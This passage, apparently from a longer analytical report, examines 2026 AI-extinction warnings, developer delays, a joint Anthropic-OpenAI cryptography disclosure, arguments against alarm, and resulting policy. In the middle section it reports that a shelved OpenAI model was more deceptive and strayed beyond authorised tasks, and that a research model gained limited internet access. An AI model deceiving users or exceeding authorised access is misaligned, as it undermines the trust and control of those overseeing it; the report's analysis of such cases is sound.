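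Hubinger also criticised his employer's progress, saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more intelligent than people would do what its developers intend (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This statement is harder to explain as advertising than the 10% figure, because it suggests that the company cannot control what it is trying to build. Hubinger also knows more about this subject than about the probability of extinction, because he can see from inside the company how far the research has got, while extinction also depends on future discoveries, governments and rival companies.

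Hubinger also offered some reassurance. The Rundown AI reports that he considers today's models low-risk and sees the danger in AI that improves itself. This is consistent with his warning of a 10% risk over ten years, because if the danger comes only from future systems, nearly all of the risk falls in the later years instead of being spread evenly at about 1% a year. A 2027 without disaster would therefore be almost no evidence against his warning, though people who remember only the 10% may count it as a false alarm.

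Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I" when giving the 10% figure, so the figure is not Anthropic's official estimate. Coxon's deadline is the end of this decade, while Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036. Novara Media's article quotes Coxon's deadline correctly, but its headline wrongly attributes the longer period to him.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) credits Hubinger with making Coxon's warning far more explosive. That is plausible, because readers could not dismiss Hubinger as a disgruntled former employee, as they could Coxon. Hourly figures for the post would show whether it spread faster after Hubinger replied, though some of the later readers would have found it without the reply.

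By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. People can check these claims against the company's conduct now, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI let a test continue in June despite an alert but later delayed training and held back a model.

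Robinson's old job matters because he was in charge of the reports that the public depends on to learn what a developer found in its tests. If the person in charge of those reports doubts the company's culture, readers have some reason to trust the reports less. But he could think the culture was broken and still have written accurate reports.

### When companies slow down

A company can announce a danger in an afternoon, but it may lose customers if it delays a model. A delay should therefore be stronger evidence of what the company believes. Suppose that 90% of developers that take a danger seriously would give a speech about it, and so would 60% of those that do not. A listener who was 50% confident that a developer was serious should become 60% confident after hearing its speech. If 40% of serious developers would delay a model and only 5% of the others would, a delay should raise her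 confidence from 50% to 89%. These figures are invented, but a delay is probably stronger evidence than a speech in practice too.

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. After the break-in, it delayed some training runs and held back its Astra model. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

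OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the company would make a large sacrifice for safety, because few customers want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November. A harder test would be a model that customers were eager to buy and that was dangerous only to other people.

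On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

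The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. One likely reason is that other work continues during the delay, including Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work. Someone who assumed that the delay postponed the danger by a full six weeks would be far too reassured.

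Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on these might help even if, as the estimate suggests, dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The public would need to know what Anthropic did with the time, such as which weaknesses it fixed and whether outsiders checked the work. Otherwise, people can judge only what the company gave up by delaying, which may show that it was sincere but not that the delay helped.

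A delay can also alarm people, as precautions slightly alarmed them in the mobile phone experiments, but nobody appears to have tested whether these announcements had that effect. OpenAI's pauses came so close to the break-in, Coxon's resignation and Robinson's departure that an October poll could not have separated their effects.

### A warning with its evidence withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the US government before announcing them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither company named the affected algorithms or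 explained its methods.

Secrecy usually harms trust, but here the companies had a good reason for it. A full explanation might have told attackers what to do before anyone could replace the weak algorithms. But a company with nothing to show could give the same reason, so confirmation by a body with less to gain is especially valuable. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat.

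That settles whether there was a discovery, but not why the companies announced it as they did. They may have wanted to hurry others towards safer encryption. The announcement also advertised how powerful their unreleased models are, which may have been another motive. The advice to switch is equally good whatever their motives were.

The reassurance may still have puzzled people, because three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Saying that there is no immediate threat is consistent with urging networks to start now, but the public needs to be told why. Replacing encryption across a large network takes years, and an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them once he is able to decrypt them.

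The companies also described a remedy and said they would switch to the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. This meets Witte's condition better than a warning of extinction can. Most people cannot change their bank's encryption, but the bank can, and it knows which standards to adopt.

Bitcoin's price fell sharply as the news spread. Traders evidently thought the news mattered, but they may still have believed the reassurance. If they came to see a 5% chance that Bitcoin would eventually become worthless, its price should drop by about 5% at once, even if no attack was possible for years. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but this could not reassure traders much because Bitcoin uses a different kind of cryptography to prove who owns each coin. Traders are also a poor sample of the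 public because they have money at stake and respond partly to what they expect other traders to do.

This reassurance could still backfire. If someone exploits one of the weaknesses before most networks have switched, people will remember "no immediate threat" and may not care how many months "immediate" was meant to cover.

### The case against alarm

Powerful officials also offered reassurance. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy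 of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million. That November, its sister organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy in place of separate state laws. Brockman's support makes it hard to divide the industry into those who warn and those who reassure, since OpenAI's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction risk from AI.

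Parts of this case are reasonable. Fifty different state laws would burden a start-up more than a large developer, and delaying useful medical systems harms patients. Past alarms have also proved exaggerated. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the versions already available. That false alarm did little harm, however, and today's models can do far more damage than GPT-2 could.

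The accusation of fearmongering is weaker as an argument about danger, because a bad motive does not make a warning false. It also does not favour a particular policy. Gebru, like Sacks, accuses executives of regulatory capture, but she wants more outside oversight, while he wanted fewer state rules. The accusation also fits Coxon and Bonta poorly, because Coxon had left his developer and called for a slowdown, and Bonta is suing a developer.

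Many of these statements are also unlikely to backfire, because events can hardly contradict them. Vance spoke about how to win the AI race, not how large the danger is. Jensen Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, which only that event could disprove. The break-in at Hugging Face contradicted neither man, though it would have embarrassed anyone who had promised that developers could contain their models.

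No public experiment seems to have measured whether the advertisements calmed anyone. The surveys found that large majorities favoured guardrails in 2026, but support might have been higher without the advertising. Reassurance can also affect policy without persuading the public. For example, as President Trump's adviser, Sacks could have influenced his December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

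### From warnings to policy

A government that acts after a warning may have acted for other reasons, so the best evidence of influence is a document in which the people who acted cite the warning or the incident as a reason.

| Response in 2026 | Documented link | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| California sues OpenAI (16 November) | The state investigated because of the break-in | That experts' warnings also contributed |
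| Public Citizen and other nonprofits sue five AI companies (12 November) | The suit cites company leaders' own warnings | That the groups would not have sued otherwise |
| The Federal Trade Commission demands documents and testimony (summer to October) | It reportedly asked about safety incidents | That a particular incident or warning started the inquiry |
| The United States and China begin a dialogue on AI (September) | None found | That Coxon's warning hastened it |
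| Six AI companies sign a White House accord (October) | None found | That public alarm led to it |
| The British prime minister calls for international principles (30 November) | He warned of a danger that Hubinger had also named | That he was responding to Hubinger or Coxon |

The dates of the dialogue and the accord come from issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covered Coxon's resignation on 15 September, the dialogue on 29 September and the accord on 13 October. The sequence suggests a link, but governments usually prepare such agreements for some time before announcing them, so Coxon's post could have hurried the final stages without being the cause.

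Public Citizen's case, filed in San Francisco, is the most clearly linked to what experts said. The nonprofits want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They cite the executives' warnings as evidence that the companies know the technology could threaten humanity. If a court accepts this, giving a warning will become legally riskier for developers. In the updating example, a developer's warnings were the most persuasive but also the rarest. The public could then hear fewer warnings from the companies but have better reason to believe each one.

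The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its ordinary power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can examine whether the companies kept their safety promises without deciding how likely extinction is. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The inquiry began in the summer, so Coxon's September post could not have caused it, but the post may have encouraged the commission to ask for more.

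The year's warnings led to less action in Congress. Barmann noted in November that a comprehensive AI bill had not passed, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Public concern and high approval of guardrails in polls had not been enough either. Some members may have opposed particular clauses, and others may have doubted that their voters would reward them for acting.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Starting with principles makes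 sense because Britain cannot control American or Chinese developers on its own. It also lets him share the public's alarm now and postpone binding rules.

Burnham spoke on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. If he had spoken a day later, many people would probably have assumed that the announcement prompted his speech. Drafts of the speech, or officials' advice to him, could show which warnings he had in mind.
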